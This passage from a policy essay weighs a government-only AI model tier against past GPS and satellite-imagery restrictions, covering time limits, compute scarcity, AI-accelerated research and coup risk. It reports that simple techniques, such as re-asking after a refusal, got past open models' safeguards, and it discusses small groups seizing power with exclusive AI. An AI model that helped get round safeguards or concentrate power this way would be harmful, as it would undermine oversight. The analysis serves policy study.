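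The Pentagon could test its ability to jam GPS regionally before it gave up SA. Jamming follows known physical laws, so engineers could measure which receivers failed and at what distance. Safeguards on an AI model are harder to test. A company can show that they stop known tricks, but it can't try every way of phrasing a request, so it can't rule out new ones. Officials who wanted proof as strong as the Pentagon had in 2000 might never get it.

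American safeguards also don't apply to models that the United States doesn't control. An American jammer could block Europe's Galileo in a war zone as well as GPS, but no American company can refuse a request to a Chinese model running on someone else's computers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open models. Those models occasionally refused a task, but the testers could usually get past a refusal by asking again.

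Foreign open models make it less useful to withhold an American model from the public, because an attacker can use something similar. But they also make officials more eager to give trusted defenders a head start with the best model. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to the first version of Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models spread. A government could justify a tier on those grounds even if it knew the tier couldn't last.

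### Limits that expire

The 2020 rule for commercial satellites set default time limits. Those limits removed 39 conditions in 2023, even though no foreign company had matched the best American radar images. An AI rule could similarly let officials reserve a model for government use for a fixed period and require a cabinet member to justify any extension. Companies could then plan for a known release date.

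The satellite rule's time limits would be much too long for AI. On METR's trend, a model reserved for the government for one year would come out alongside others that could handle tasks ten times longer. After three years, the longest default period for a satellite, the factor would be 2^10, or about 1,000. Nobody can reliably extend the trend that far, but even much slower progress would make the model obsolete. A deadline would have to fall within a few months to be useful. The 30 days in President Trump's June order are much closer to that timescale.

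A deadline for each model also wouldn't end the tier, because each new model could start a new period of government-only use. NOAA's rule worked differently in practice because a satellite stays in orbit for years. Once the limits on Umbra's radar satellites ended, the company could sell the best images from those satellites for the rest of their working lives. An AI company might get permission to sell one model just as the government reserved the next. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit how far ahead the government may be, or how much of the time it may be ahead, as well as how long it may reserve each model.

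Time limits make sense only if the government uses the time to prepare. Under the satellite rule, the military was supposed to hide or move what a new sensor might reveal. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix their systems. That period would need to be long enough for developers to find flaws and write fixes, and for people to install them, because a patch can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security patches that had not yet reached users, and the model built working attacks against six versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

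Officials may also be more reluctant to let an AI limit expire than a satellite limit. Shutter control still lets the government halt some satellite companies' sales in a war, but AISI notes that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. This is a good reason to treat the release of weights separately, but a weaker objection to a deadline for ending limits on hosted models, because the company can shut those models off again, as Anthropic did in June.

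### Scarce computing power

An additional GPS user doesn't weaken the signal for anyone else, but every AI answer takes computing power that someone else could have used. A government could therefore create an AI tier without restricting access to any model, by buying enough computing power to run the model on a scale that others can't afford. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that AI companies already get much more than the public can from the same models because they run them with vastly more computing power.

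This is more like the Pentagon's purchase of the Ikonos satellite's time over Afghanistan than like Selective Availability. It would be hard to remove, because there would be no restriction for an official to lift. The best remedy is more supply, and supply is growing quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing power added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

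Scarce computing power also strengthens the American position against foreign substitutes. France needed only a few satellites to photograph any place on Earth, so a modest programme could break the American lead in images. A country that wants to offer AI to millions of users needs large data centres as well as a good model. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China also gets some chips illegally, and Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia.

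Yet Chinese developers have stayed only a few months behind with a small share of the world's computing power. The shortage limits how many people they can serve and experiments they can run, but it has not stopped them from producing a strong model. Someone who wants to replace a restricted AI for one difficult task needs only such a model's weights and some rented computers. Scarce computing power would therefore do more to protect a government's advantage in using AI on a huge scale than its exclusive hold on any single capability.

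### Could a small lead grow?

The best reason to doubt that rivals will keep ending AI tiers, as they ended limits on satellite images, is that a stronger AI model may help build its successor. Whoever has the model first could therefore pull further ahead. Sharper satellite images don't give this advantage because they don't help anyone build the next satellite.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this effect. According to Mowshowitz, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. He adds that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace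 had barely changed.

Suppose a leader's time horizon doubles every 1.8 months because it uses its own reserved model for research, while a follower's doubles every 3.6 months. If the follower starts three months behind, measured at its own slower rate, the leader's horizon is initially 1.8 times as long. After a year, the leader's horizon has grown about 100-fold and the follower's tenfold, so the leader's is 18 times as long. A foreign company that could match any reserved model within months in 2026 would fall steadily further behind.

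The example is deliberately extreme, because followers can also use AI in their research, including open models and the best public closed ones, and can learn from published papers and people who change jobs. AISI's later tests suggest that the lag in cybersecurity broadly held through 2026, after narrowing from the year before. If leaders had already begun to pull decisively ahead, the lag should have grown, unless all the extra progress was in models that AISI did not see.

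There is also evidence that AI can't yet do some of the most important research work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Choosing what to study may remain a bottleneck even when AI writes most of the code.

Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement because much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic removed most of what METR found informative from the published assessment because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable commercial motive, but it leaves the public unable to check the central claim. Anyone with a receiver could measure the effect of SA, whereas even the danger threshold for government preview of an AI model is classified, as RUSI notes. People are less likely to campaign against a restriction when they can't tell what they are losing.

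### Slow adoption or concentrated power?

How much a government-only lead would matter depends on how quickly AI changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect its effects to arrive over decades, because after a capability is invented, it takes time to build useful products with it and get people to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, an agency that gets a model three months early gains little, because it will need far longer to learn to use it. The armed forces' slow progress with M-code receivers supports this view.

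Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that this concentrates power and leaves society fragile, because everyone depends on the restrictions holding. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, as the 2020 satellite rule made the military do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns about what a small group could do with advanced AI before everyone else caught up. Someone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, which would weaken that check. The paper lists exclusive access to powerful capabilities as one of the main risks and recommends that several independent institutions share access, so that no single group has capabilities that the others can't match or monitor.

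Neither satellite tier posed this danger. A general with a more accurate GPS receiver still needed troops who would follow orders, and a president with sharper satellite images still needed people to act on them. The satellite comparison is therefore little help in judging the worst that could happen under an AI tier, even if it is a good guide to how quickly rivals would catch up.

The disagreement is partly about how long a lead must last to be dangerous. If a takeover would need years of preparation and thousands of willing people, foreign competitors and commercial pressure would probably end the advantage in time. But an open-weight equivalent that appeared three to seven months later would be too late if a group could take over in weeks with a model nobody else had. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption is strongest for hospitals, offices and factories, where AI has to fit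 around existing staff and rules. It applies less well to hacking or AI research, where a model can work mostly on computers and its owner can start using it the day it is ready.

The two pairs of concerns lead to different safeguards. Someone who expects slow change can rely mainly on competition to end a tier, and should worry most about government rules that block competition. Someone who fears concentrated power can't wait for the market, because the danger is greatest before a substitute appears. From the day the government got a reserved model, they would need Congress, the courts or an independent inspector to see what it could do and who was using it.
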